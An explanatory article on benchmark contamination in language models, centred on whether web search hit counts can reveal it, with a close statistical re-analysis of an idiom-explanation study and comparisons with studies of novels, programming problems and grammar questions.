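# Testing language models for benchmark contamination with web search hit counts

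## What is benchmark contamination, and why test for it indirectly?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, called its pretraining corpus. Developers collect much of that writing from the web, and most benchmarks are on the web too. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. An item is one question, phrase or problem from the test set.

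*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. Similarly, a model that reproduces a solution it has read gets the same credit as one that works the solution out, so the first model's score overstates how well it will do on new problems. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case in which OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said there was no contamination. It later emerged that the model solved all of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample and the newer ones may have been harder, but a difference in difficulty alone would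 rarely cause a model to go from solving every problem to solving none.

Exposure and memorisation are related to contamination but distinct from it. Exposure is how often, and in what form, an item appeared during a model's training. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce or use a specific training text, as opposed to a general skill. A model can be trained on an item once and retain nothing of it, or retain the question but not the answer.

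### How test items reach the training data

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a filtered crawl of English web pages with about 156 billion tokens (roughly, words) that was used to train Google's T5 model. The paper describes two ways a test can end up in such a crawl. People may build the test from text that was already online, such as film reviews or news articles, or someone may upload the finished test, for instance to the code-sharing site GitHub. Zhang and colleagues add a route that bypasses the web. Researchers send test items to a model through its developer's own service, and the developer may store those queries and train later models on them. Search engines can't count these copies. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks soon turn up in other repositories, discussion forums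 and derivative datasets, and even benchmarks with restricted access can leak into training data indirectly.

The effect of contamination depends a good deal on whether the training data includes the answers as well as the questions. In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6% of the test sentences in C4, because they come from Wikipedia, but only 1.8% of the questions. A model trained on those sentences has seen some background but not the answers. In XSum, the task is to summarise a news article, and 15.5% of the target summaries, which are the answers, appeared in C4 word for word, so a model could copy them. None of the leaked answers that Dodge and colleagues found came from uploaded copies of a test, though their crawl dates from April 2019.

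The wording can also differ between the test and the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact duplicates from semantic duplicates. Exact duplicates contain the test item verbatim apart from formatting, while semantic duplicates look different but share its logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched the open training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, using all of the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining corpus. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate there, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. The most common kind was a different problem statement with the same algorithm (63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs).

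One could fairly call that last kind ordinary learning, since a student who has practised an algorithm on other exercises has not cheated. Angulo and colleagues count a case as direct contamination if the item itself reached the corpus in any form, including a translation or a partial paraphrase, and they put familiarity with a general template in a separate class. Paraphrases can help a model. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model scored at the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test items, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that noisy or altered copies can raise scores almost as much as clean training examples from the same domain.

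### The direct check

Anyone who has the training data can search it for test items. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) give the best-known early example in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They had meant to remove all overlaps with their benchmarks from the corpus before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. To measure the effect of the remaining overlaps, they flagged every item that shared a run of 13 words with the corpus (or the whole item, if it was shorter), scored the model on the remaining "clean" items, and compared that with the score on the full test. A lower clean score would suggest that contamination had inflated the result.

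In a quarter of the benchmarks, the check flagged more than half of the items, but most scores hardly changed. Benchmarks with a larger share of flagged items did not show larger changes. Brown and colleagues had access to the corpus, but they still had two possible explanations for this lack of correlation: the check had flagged far too many items, or contamination has little effect.

Brown and colleagues settled some cases by reading the overlaps by hand. The check had flagged over 90% of items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, but in every overlap they inspected, the corpus held the source passage without the questions and answers. LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, did seem to have substantial real contamination, but the model's score on the clean items was within 0.5% of its score on the full set. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning,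 the clean score was 3 percentage points lower, which looks like inflation from contamination. But a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so they suspected, but could not prove, that the flagged items were simply easier. The same doubt applies to any method that compares common items with rare ones.

Choosing a matching rule means balancing false alarms against missed copies. Thirteen shared words may be only a stock phrase. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a standard opening for questions in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Dodge and colleagues required the whole text to match, ignoring only capitals and punctuation, which avoids most false alarms but misses anything reworded. Developers have mostly kept to matching strings. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the disclosed procedures for nine models and found n-gram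 lengths from 10 to 20. They found only one mention of a check on meaning, for Google's Gemini 2.5, with no details of how it worked. When they ran published procedures and other standard filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

Developers sometimes miss verbatim copies too. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the model's developers had reported results. They have since fixed the error.

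### Why outsiders turn to proxies

Spiesberger and colleagues could find that mistake only because the Olmo team publishes its data, which few developers do. Of 30 models that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, four had open training data and another five had published overlap figures or filtering methods. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and concluded that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

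Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Mythos 5.1 scored over 90% on ArXivMath, whose problems came from abstracts of mathematics papers posted in June 2026. The training data may extend into that month. Anthropic writes that it has not verified whether the data included the abstracts and cannot rule out some contamination. Outsiders cannot check the data themselves. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer, because that is often the truthful answer for closed models.

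Nobody can observe a model's exposure to a test item, so researchers need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. One candidate is the hit count, the number of results a search engine reports for the item, which researchers have tried on idioms among other things. Another is the generation likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to producing the item's text. If exposure explains the model's score, the model should do better on items with a higher value of either proxy.

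### Measuring agreement between two orderings

To test this, researchers rank the items by hit count and by score, then compare the two rankings. A rank correlation measures how well they agree, from -1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), with 0 meaning no overall tendency either way. In the following invented example, a model attempts each of five items ten times.

| Item | Hit count | Correct answers out of 10 | Rank by hits | Rank by score |
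|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 900 | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| C | 12,000 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 350,000 | 9 | 4 | 4.5 |
| E | 8,000,000 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Items B and D tie on score, so they share the average of ranks 4 and 5.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on the ranks. The average rank is 3, so for each item we subtract 3 from both ranks and multiply the results. A gives (-2) × (-1) = 2, B gives (-1) × 1.5 = -1.5, C gives 0, D gives 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and E gives 0. These add up to 2. The squared differences add up to 10 for the hit ranks and 9.5 for the score ranks, so rho = 2 / √(10 × 9.5), or about 0.21.

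Kendall's tau-b compares items in pairs, and five items make ten pairs. In five pairs, the item with more hits also has the higher score (A and B, A and D, A and E, C and D, C and E). In four, it has the lower score (A and C, B and C, B and E, D and E). B and D tie on score. Tau-b subtracts the four disagreements from the five agreements, then divides by the square root of the number of pairs not tied on hits (10) times the number not tied on score (9). That gives (5 - 4) / √(10 × 9), or about 0.11. Both coefficients are slightly positive, but five items are too few for either to mean anything.

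Ranks suit hit counts because the counts are so uneven. In the raw figures above, item E alone accounts for about 80% of the total squared deviation from the mean, so an ordinary correlation would mostly reflect how the model did on E. Ranks avoid this problem, and neither rank coefficient would change if the search engine had reported 80 million hits for E or overstated every count tenfold. Ranks don't protect against errors that put the items in the wrong order.

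Tau-b and rho can also understate a relationship when each item is marked right or wrong, because the scores are then almost all ties. Suppose a model gets 90% of a large test right, every item has a different hit count, and all the wrong answers fall on the rarest items. No relationship between hit count and score could be stronger, but tau-b is only about 0.42 and rho about 0.52. A small coefficient on an easy test is therefore weaker evidence of no relationship than it looks.

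### From hit count to score

The test compares hit counts with scores, but two quantities that nobody has measured lie in between. The full chain runs:

hit count → frequency on the web → frequency in the training data → score

Inferring web frequency from hit counts assumes that the search engine's figure, usually an estimate, at least ranks texts correctly by how common they are online. Inferring the contents of training data from web frequency assumes that developers collect text roughly in proportion to how often it appears online. This may not hold, because developers can remove repeated text. Anthropic lists this step, called deduplication, among its cleaning methods, so a passage with a thousand copies online might appear only once in the training data. Private datasets can also contain passages with no hits at all.

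The last step assumes that more exposure produces a better score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) gives this some experimental support: small models scored higher on a mathematics test when their corpus held more copies of it. But GPT-3's results on LAMBADA show that real contamination can leave a score almost unchanged. The effect depends largely on what the copies contain. A search for the wording of a question counts pages that quote the question, whether or not they give the answer, and misses pages that give the answer in other words. If any of the three steps fails, the correlation between hit counts and scores can weaken or disappear, even when the model has seen the test.

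## How does the hit-count test work?

*CLIX* (Gluck, von der Wense and Pacheco, 2025) is a convenient example because it reports both proxies and nearly all of the figures. The study examines whether language models can explain English idioms to learners in the learners' own language. An idiom is a phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words, such as "kick the bucket". *CLIX* appeared online in January 2025 and in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July. Contamination was a side issue, covered in one paragraph and a short appendix.

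### The task and the scores

The model gets an English idiom and has to explain it in Spanish or German. For "dice with death", GPT wrote in Spanish that it meant doing something dangerous that could end in death. The raters thought this too literal, because "death" in the idiom only stands for danger.

The idioms come from EPIE (Saxena and Paul, 2020, *EPIE Dataset*), a collection of 25,206 English sentences from the British National Corpus that contain 717 different idioms. Gluck and colleagues dropped the idioms that lacked an explanation or an example sentence and named the remaining 628 EPIE-ME. They split these at random into 278 for training, 150 for choosing settings (the development split) and 200 for the final test. Each idiom has a reference explanation in English, translated into Spanish and German with Google Translate. Native speakers checked the explanations of the 200 test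 idioms in all three languages and corrected them where necessary.

The contamination check covers two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, both now old and much weaker than current models. Gluck and colleagues also trained two earlier models, T5 and mT5, on the task, but these did far worse. The best results came from giving GPT-3.5 Turbo five worked examples, asking it for an explanation in English, and then having it translate its answer.

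The automatic score for an explanation comes from SBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The score measures how close the tested model's explanation is to the English reference, with 100 for a perfect match. GPT's best average on the test split was 71.84, and Llama's was 60.16.

This is a rough measure of whether an explanation is right. In a separate experiment, Gluck and colleagues asked GPT to translate the idioms without explaining them. The translations averaged about 45, slightly more than the best explanations from T5. For 14.5% of the test idioms in Spanish and 18.5% in German, the translation scored above 40 even though a native speaker judged it poor or unnatural.

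They therefore also had two native Spanish speakers, both computational linguists, rate the best model's Spanish explanations from 1 to 5. Fluency averaged 4.70 and accuracy 4.78. The raters agreed fairly well on fluency (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.642, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on accuracy (0.417). One rater seemed to take marks off when an explanation began with the literal meaning, and the other did not. Because the averages were so close to 5, most explanations must have received nearly full marks, which left little variation for a proxy to explain.

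### The two proxies

Gluck and colleagues had no access to either model's training data, so they assumed that both models had seen "almost the entire internet". They reasoned that if contamination explained the scores, the models should do best on the idioms that people use most online. This strong assumption is meant to connect web frequency to training data, but it isn't quite the one they need. A model that had read the whole web would have seen every idiom, so any difference between idioms would have to come from how often it had seen each one.

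Their first proxy is the hit count that Google's API (its interface for programs) returned for the idiom. They searched for only one form of each idiom, without allowing for changes of tense or extra words in the middle. An exact search for "bite the dust" misses "bit the dust", and one for "keep an eye on" misses "keep a keen eye on". About half of the idioms in EPIE (358 of 717) can vary like this, and the rest, such as "as soon as possible", are fixed. Exact searches would therefore undercount the variable idioms relative to the fixed ones, which changes the ranking. Gluck and colleagues don't say whether they put the idioms in quotation marks. Without them, the count could include pages that contain the words but not the phrase.

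The second proxy is generation likelihood, which they measured only for Llama. They replaced the idiom in a sentence with a blank, showed Llama ten worked examples, and asked it to fill in the blank. The proxy is the probability that Llama assigned to the missing idiom. A high probability suggests that Llama knows the idiom well, but it also depends on how easy the idiom is to guess from the rest of the sentence.

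### The correlations

Gluck and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between the proxies and the scores. For the human ratings they used only tau-b, because many ratings were tied.

| Score | Proxy | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT similarity | Hit count | -0.181 | -0.123 |
| Llama similarity | Hit count | -0.293 | -0.205 |
| Llama similarity | Llama's generation likelihood | -0.030 | -0.021 |
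| Fluency rating | Hit count | not reported | -0.141 |
| Accuracy rating | Hit count | not reported | -0.067 |
| Fluency rating | Llama's generation likelihood | not reported | -0.159 |
| Accuracy rating | Llama's generation likelihood | not reported | 0.072 |

All but one of these numbers are negative, though they should be positive if contamination explained the scores. Gluck and colleagues describe them all as very close to 0, "indicating no association whatsoever", and report "no correlation" in the main text.

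If there are hardly any ties, a tau-b of -0.123 means that, of two idioms picked at random, the one with more hits has the better GPT score about 44% of the time. For Llama, with a tau-b of -0.205, it is about 40%. With no association, it would be 50%.

The last two rows of the table are hard to interpret because the raters judged explanations from GPT, the best model, but the likelihoods come from Llama. These two coefficients therefore seem to compare how well GPT explained an idiom with how familiar the idiom was to Llama. The two models probably learned from much of the same web text, so the comparison may have some value, but it is a very indirect test of what was in GPT's training data.

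Gluck and colleagues also sorted the idioms by hit count, divided them into four equal groups and averaged the scores in each.

| Idioms grouped by hit count | GPT similarity | Llama similarity | Fluency rating | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest hits | 71.76 | 63.40 | 4.85 | 4.78 |
| Second quarter | 72.60 | 61.99 | 4.70 | 4.86 |
| Third quarter | 69.71 | 60.85 | 4.58 | 4.80 |
| Most hits | 67.62 | 55.81 | 4.67 | 4.69 |

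Llama's score falls at every step, by 7.6 points in total, with about two thirds of the drop between the last two groups. GPT's score peaks in the second quarter and then drops by 5 points. Gluck and colleagues note that the Llama results "show an inverse relationship", which is hard to reconcile with there being no association at all.

### Could the negative correlations be chance?

A correlation from a sample of idioms will differ somewhat from the correlation across a much larger collection of similar idioms. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that underlying value, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of samples. Gluck and colleagues report no intervals, but we can calculate them if we know how many idioms they used.

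The paper doesn't give that number either, but it was most likely the 200 in the test split. The four group averages have a mean of 4.70 for fluency and 4.78 for accuracy, exactly the same as the overall ratings. The corresponding mean for GPT's similarity is 70.4, which fits the test split better than the development split, where GPT's best reported average was 68.79.

The calculation starts by converting rho to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly the same size whatever its value (the Fisher scale):

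z = ½ ln((1 + rho) / (1 - rho))

On this scale, the standard error for n items is approximately √(1.06 / (n - 3)), where the 1.06 allows for the use of ranks. With n = 200, the standard error is 0.0734. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.144, to either side of z. For GPT and hit counts, rho is -0.181, so z is -0.183 and the interval runs from -0.327 to -0.039. Converting the endpoints back to rho with rho = (e^(2z) - 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) gives -0.32 and -0.04.

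| Correlation | rho | z | Interval for z | 95% interval for rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT similarity and hit count | -0.181 | -0.183 | -0.327 to -0.039 | -0.32 to -0.04 |
| Llama similarity and hit count | -0.293 | -0.302 | -0.446 to -0.158 | -0.42 to -0.16 |
| Llama similarity and generation likelihood | -0.030 | -0.030 | -0.174 to 0.114 | -0.17 to 0.11 |

Only the correlation with generation likelihood is compatible with zero. Both correlations with hit counts are negative over the whole of their intervals.

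This doesn't depend much on the guess about sample size. GPT's interval would exclude zero with at least 125 idioms, and Llama's with at least 48, so both would still exclude zero if the check had used the 150 idioms in the development split.

I would put more weight on the Llama result than on the GPT one.

If there were no association, a sample of 200 would produce a correlation as far from zero as GPT's about once in 80 tries, and any of the table's seven coefficients might have stood out by chance. A correlation as far from zero as Llama's would occur less than once in 20,000 tries. The two results are based on the same idioms and hit counts, so they don't confirm each other independently.

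The same formula would be unreliable for the human ratings, which have only a few possible values. In Ruscio's simulations, such formulas gave less accurate intervals for this kind of data than for continuous measurements. Calculating a better interval would require the ratings for each idiom. But the two fluency coefficients, -0.141 and -0.159, are slightly further from zero than GPT's tau-b of -0.123 for similarity, so there is no good reason to treat them as zero.

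Gluck and colleagues are right that the associations are weak. Rho squared, the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, is about 3% for GPT and 9% for Llama. They are also right that the scores do not rise with hit counts, and their evidence for this is stronger than they claim, because both intervals exclude a positive correlation. But a negative correlation needs an explanation, and whatever causes it could also be hiding a benefit from exposure.

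### Why might common idioms score lower?

Gluck and colleagues do not offer a reason for the negative sign, so the following explanations are only hypotheses.

One complication is that many common phrases also have a literal use. "Building bridges" appears on pages about engineering as well as pages about diplomacy, and a search engine counts both, so such a phrase can have a very high hit count without being an especially common idiom. The literal uses might also mislead the model. Saxena and Paul give a similar reason for the failures of machine translation, where the words of an idiom occur so often in their ordinary sense that the literal meaning overrides the idiomatic one. One of GPT's mistakes fits this account, though it is only a single example. GPT explained "one's flesh and blood" as the physical body, often used to emphasise someone's human side, when the phrase means a person's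 family. A better check would be to read a sample of the search results for each idiom, estimate what share of them are idiomatic, adjust the hit counts by that share, and correlate the adjusted counts with the scores.

Common phrases may also have more meanings than rare ones. If the reference explanation covers one sense and the model describes another, the model gets a low score even if its answer matches a dictionary definition.

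Idiom length could matter too. The test idioms average about three words. A two-word phrase will usually get more hits than a six-word one and gives the model fewer clues to its meaning. Anyone with the item-level data could test this by comparing idioms of the same length.

Finally, the similarity score may be partly to blame. Common idioms may be easier to explain in several different ways, so a correct explanation would look less like the reference. The human ratings weakly support this. GPT's accuracy rating hardly changes with hit count (4.78 in the lowest group and 4.69 in the highest), while its similarity score drops by about 4 points. But the ratings are so close to the maximum that they might not show a real decline.

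If common idioms are harder to explain, or harder to score well on, for any of these reasons, exposure could still have helped the models. For example, if frequent exposure added 3 points to a common idiom's score and the idiom's literal uses took away 7, the score would fall by 4 points and wouldn't show the benefit of exposure.

### What the search left out

Gluck and colleagues set out to address the worry that the models had seen "the idiom-explanation pairs" in their dataset, but they searched for the idioms alone. A blog post whose author feels "under the weather" adds as much to the hit count as a dictionary entry that defines the phrase, and for a common idiom the blog posts presumably far outnumber the dictionary entries. The count measures how often people use an idiom, which may have little to do with how often they explain it.

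The source of the explanations therefore matters. Gluck and colleagues describe EPIE as a corpus with definitions, but Saxena and Paul describe only sentences with the idioms marked in them. Saxena and Paul took their list of idioms from an older dataset called IMIL, which does include meanings. Agrawal, Kumar and colleagues built IMIL, which maps 2,208 English idioms to seven Indian languages. As they explain in *No more beating about the bush*, they crawled websites to collect more than 5,000 idioms with their meanings and sample uses, then kept those that also appeared in collections of American English, with a minimum count of 25.

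IMIL dates from 2018, well before GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.1 was trained. The explanations in EPIE-ME seem likely to come from IMIL, though neither paper confirms this. If they do, many of the idiom-explanation pairs were on public web pages years before either model existed. Even if they don't, those websites had already published a meaning for the same idioms, and a paraphrased definition could help a model almost as much as the exact one.

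The test can miss contamination from websites that list idioms, because such a site normally gives each idiom a single entry, whether it is common or rare. Suppose the training data included 20 of these sites, and each explained all 200 test idioms. The model would have seen every explanation equally often, but the hit counts would still vary enormously. The correlation could then be zero or negative even though every test item was contaminated.

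The choice of idioms also makes an effect of exposure harder to see. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately removed rare idioms, and Saxena and Paul then lost most of the remaining list when they searched for examples in the British National Corpus. Most of the idioms left in the test will have appeared many times in the training data of any model trained on the web. A few more exposures would probably matter less for these than for an obscure idiom.

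A positive correlation between scores and hit counts would also have been ambiguous, because learning from ordinary use could have explained it as well as leaked explanations could. A student can solve a new mathematics problem by reasoning, but nobody can reliably work out what "kick the bucket" means from its words. People learn idioms from use or from explanations, and a model trained on thousands of ordinary sentences containing an idiom may have learned its meaning without a definition. Gluck and colleagues suggest that GPT and Llama outperformed T5 partly because their training data probably included many of the idioms in context.

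Searching for each idiom together with a few distinctive words from its reference explanation would address the original worry more directly, but it would miss definitions worded differently. Gluck and colleagues also had a second dataset that might have helped. It has 6,218 idioms from the *Oxford Dictionary of Idioms*, 933 of them in the test split, but they report the contamination check only for EPIE-ME. With 933 idioms, the margin of error on the Fisher scale would have been 0.07 instead of 0.14.

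Both models did worse on the Oxford idioms than on EPIE-ME. GPT's best average fell from 71.84 to 68.54, and Llama's from 60.16 to 55.32. We would expect this if the EPIE-ME explanations had leaked and the Oxford ones had not. But the Oxford explanations are also about a third shorter, and Gluck and colleagues think this lowered the scores of models that tend to give long answers. Comparing explanations of equal length from the two datasets would help separate these possibilities.

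## What have other studies of online presence and performance found?

Researchers have compared online presence with model performance for novels, programming problems, grammar questions, medical exams and cryptography puzzles. Some found a clear positive link, some found none, and a few found that models did worse on material that was easier to find online.

### Novels and catalogue codes

The strongest correlations come from fiction. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. They used a task called a name cloze, in which the model gets a passage of 40 to 60 tokens with a character's name blanked out and has to supply the name. The passage contains no other names, and the task is almost impossible without knowledge of the book.

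One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got no names right. Always answering "Mary", the best fixed guess, would score 0.6%. GPT-4 attempted 100 passages from each book and got 98% of the names right in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% in the first Harry Potter novel, but averaged under 2% across 101 novels by Black authors.

To measure online presence, Chang and colleagues took ten random passages from each book, picked ten consecutive words from each passage, and searched for exact matches in Google, Bing, C4 (the web crawl that Dodge and colleagues examined) and the Pile, an open training corpus. For each source, they averaged the ten counts for each book and correlated the averages with GPT-4's scores.

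| Spearman's rho with GPT-4's score | Google | Bing | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books published before 1928 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Books published after 1928 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The older books are out of copyright in the United States, so anyone there can post the full text. Strings from *Alice* averaged 2,590 Google results, compared with 279 for *Anne of Green Gables*, on which GPT-4 scored 54%. Chang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations for later books partly to the smaller number of copies online. Low scores probably also weakened the correlations. GPT-4 averaged only about 2% to 5% on most kinds of later fiction, so many books differ by a few correct answers out of 100, and chance strongly affects their ranking.

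The study also includes a small check against known training data. BERT, an older Google model, scored close to zero on almost every book but got 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Chang and colleagues then looked in BookCorpus, one of BERT's training sets, and found the novel there.

A correct answer doesn't always mean that the model trained on the book itself, though. Spennemann (2023), in *What has ChatGPT read?*, used the same task on three archaeology books, with ten sentences from each. ChatGPT consistently got one name right in the first book, two in the second and five in the third, and Spennemann could not establish that it had trained on the full texts. The missing names included those of other scholars, which a model might guess from the topic. Every genuine reference that ChatGPT produced on these subjects also appeared on Wikipedia or one of its sister sites, so it may have learned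 about the books from those sites.

*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tested models on answers that nobody could guess, the codes of concepts in an ontology. An ontology, in this sense, is a catalogue of the concepts in a field, each with its own code. In the Gene Ontology, which has 42,854 concepts, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 and "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993. Given the names, the models returned the correct codes for only a small fraction of the concepts. They did better on concepts whose name and code appeared together more often on the web, a correlation that Bombieri and colleagues describe as strong.

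### Popularity as a common cause

Chang and colleagues suspect that a novel's popularity explains both how many copies are on the web and how well GPT-4 has memorised it. They don't conclude that the web copies caused the memorisation. *Moby-Dick* is widely read, so it has many copies on the web, but it also appears in book collections that developers use for training and in quotations in academic journals. GPT-4 might have learned it entirely from a book collection, and the search count would still predict GPT-4's score on it.

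In that case the test would correctly show that the model had seen the book and would be wrong only about where. Popularity could also cause a more serious error, because people write about popular books as well as copy them. A model trained on plot summaries and reviews but not on the novel could still learn that "Ahab" is a good guess for a missing name in a whaling story.

Two papers use popularity as a proxy for presence in training data. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tests whether models can name an academic paper's authors, and assumes that highly cited papers appear more often in training data. It checks this assumption by comparing citation counts with Google hits and with counts in training corpora for a sample of 6,048 papers. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measures popularity by the number of scholarly works on a topic, and reports that models recall references more accurately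 when that number is higher. It acknowledges that the link to training data could not be verified, and that showing cause and effect would take controlled pretraining experiments.

### Comparing problems from before and after the training cutoff

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) dealt with much of this difficulty by using problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, two websites that have published them for many years. Project Euler's problems are mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had a training cutoff of September 2021, so they could have trained on problems published before then, but probably not on later ones.

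Their measure of online presence, GitHub Presence, counts how often each problem's title or identification number appears in all public GitHub repositories that mention the website, allowing for different formats. They didn't search for the wording of the problem or for its solution. But people often post their solutions on GitHub, so a mention of the title is a reasonable sign that a solution is nearby.

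For Codeforces, the models wrote programs, and the score was the share of test cases that a program passed. For Project Euler, they had to give the final answer, usually a single number, without writing any code. Roberts and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates how the score changes with each factor while holding the others fixed. Before the cutoff, it has the form:

log(odds of success) = a + b × difficulty + c × log(GitHub Presence)

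The difficulty rating comes from the website, and the model has separate values of a, b and c for problems published after the cutoff. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds ratio, e^c, is the factor by which the odds are multiplied when log(GitHub Presence) rises by one, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Odds ratio for GitHub Presence (95% interval) | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
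|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 1.478 (1.131 to 1.949) | no problems solved |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.277 (p = 0.10) | no problems solved |

The Codeforces results cover 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. For Project Euler, the numbers are 765 and 72.

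If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 100 times as many mentions is 4.6 units higher on the scale. For GPT-4 on Codeforces, that multiplies the odds of passing by 1.045^4.6, or about 1.22, which would raise a 50% pass rate to 55%. On Project Euler the factor is 1.478^4.6, or about 6, which would raise 50% to 86%. The larger effect on Project Euler makes sense because its answers are numbers, which a model can memorise more easily than a working program.

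#### Why the comparison is stronger evidence

Suppose programmers like to post solutions to well-known, straightforward problems. Those problems would have more mentions and higher pass rates even if the model had never seen them. The difficulty rating should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The coefficient before the cutoff therefore has two parts:

c before = effect of exposure + effect of everything else

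Problems from after the cutoff can't have influenced the model through exposure, so only the other part remains:

c after = effect of everything else

Subtracting one correlation from the other leaves the effect of exposure, provided that the effect of everything else stayed the same. A single correlation combines the two effects. Chang and colleagues therefore could not separate them for novels, and Gluck and colleagues could not separate them for idioms, where a positive effect of exposure and a negative effect of literal uses might have cancelled out.

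In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, a conference talk on the same work, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024) list what they would need to see before concluding that contamination had occurred: a positive association before the cutoff, none after it, and ideally a statistically significant difference between the two. On Codeforces, GPT-4 meets all three conditions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo does not, because its intervals for before and after the cutoff overlap almost completely. The paper treated the results as evidence of contamination in both models, but the talk's closing summary names only GPT-4.

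Neither model solved any Project Euler problem from after the cutoff. Because their performance on these problems did not vary, the lack of an association with GitHub Presence is uninformative. The better evidence is that the models solved some of the older problems without a program, although most of those problems need one. Roberts and colleagues say this makes them fairly sure that memorisation occurred.

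#### What else changed at the cutoff

The subtraction works only if the older and newer problems are otherwise alike, and on Codeforces they differed in several ways. The typical public test case, which competitors can see during the contest, grew from 18 characters of input to 38. For GPT-4, the odds ratio for difficulty also rose from 0.084 before the cutoff to 0.204 after it. That could be because GPT-4 had memorised mostly the easier problems, or because the problems themselves had changed. Roberts and colleagues also counted mentions in July 2023, which gave the newer problems less than two years to collect them.

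The Codeforces intervals are probably also too narrow. The regression treats every test case as a separate trial, but a correct program passes all of a problem's cases and a badly wrong one may fail them all. Some problems have over 500 cases. The results for public test cases alone should suffer less from this, because each problem has far fewer of them. On those cases, GPT-4's odds ratio is 1.044 (1.025 to 1.064) before the cutoff and 0.998 (0.964 to 1.033) after it. The difference is about 2.2 standard errors, compared with 5.7 for all test cases. This is still reasonable evidence of contamination, but weaker than it appears in the main table.

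The comparison can also miss contamination. According to *Test of Time*, whether scores fall after the cutoff depends heavily on how researchers write the questions. Fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from a text can show a very different pattern over time from questions that a language model wrote about the same text. Some existing benchmarks, such as the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, show a clear drop after the cutoff, but having a language model transform the questions could remove it.

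### Mixed and null results

#### Grammar questions

In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned a database of 192 grammatical features in 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a language uses the same word for "hand" and "arm". They searched Google for the name of each feature, adding a word or two if the name was too general ("tone" became "tone in language").

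Arčon and colleagues grouped the 192 features into domains such as word order and phonology instead of correlating them individually. They dropped three domains that had only one or two features, then compared average accuracy with average log hit counts across the remaining nine. The Pearson correlation was 0.715 for GPT-4o, 0.571 for Gemma 3 and 0.045 for Llama 3.3. They suggest that differences in training data may explain Llama's result.

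Nine points are too few to support that explanation. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.10 to 0.94 for GPT-4o and from -0.64 to 0.69 for Llama, so the true correlation could easily be the same for both models. Llama also did much better on languages with a larger digital presence. In a sample of 100 languages, its rank correlation was 0.710, close to GPT-4o's 0.734. The near-zero correlation across domains therefore doesn't show that Llama's accuracy is unrelated to what is online.

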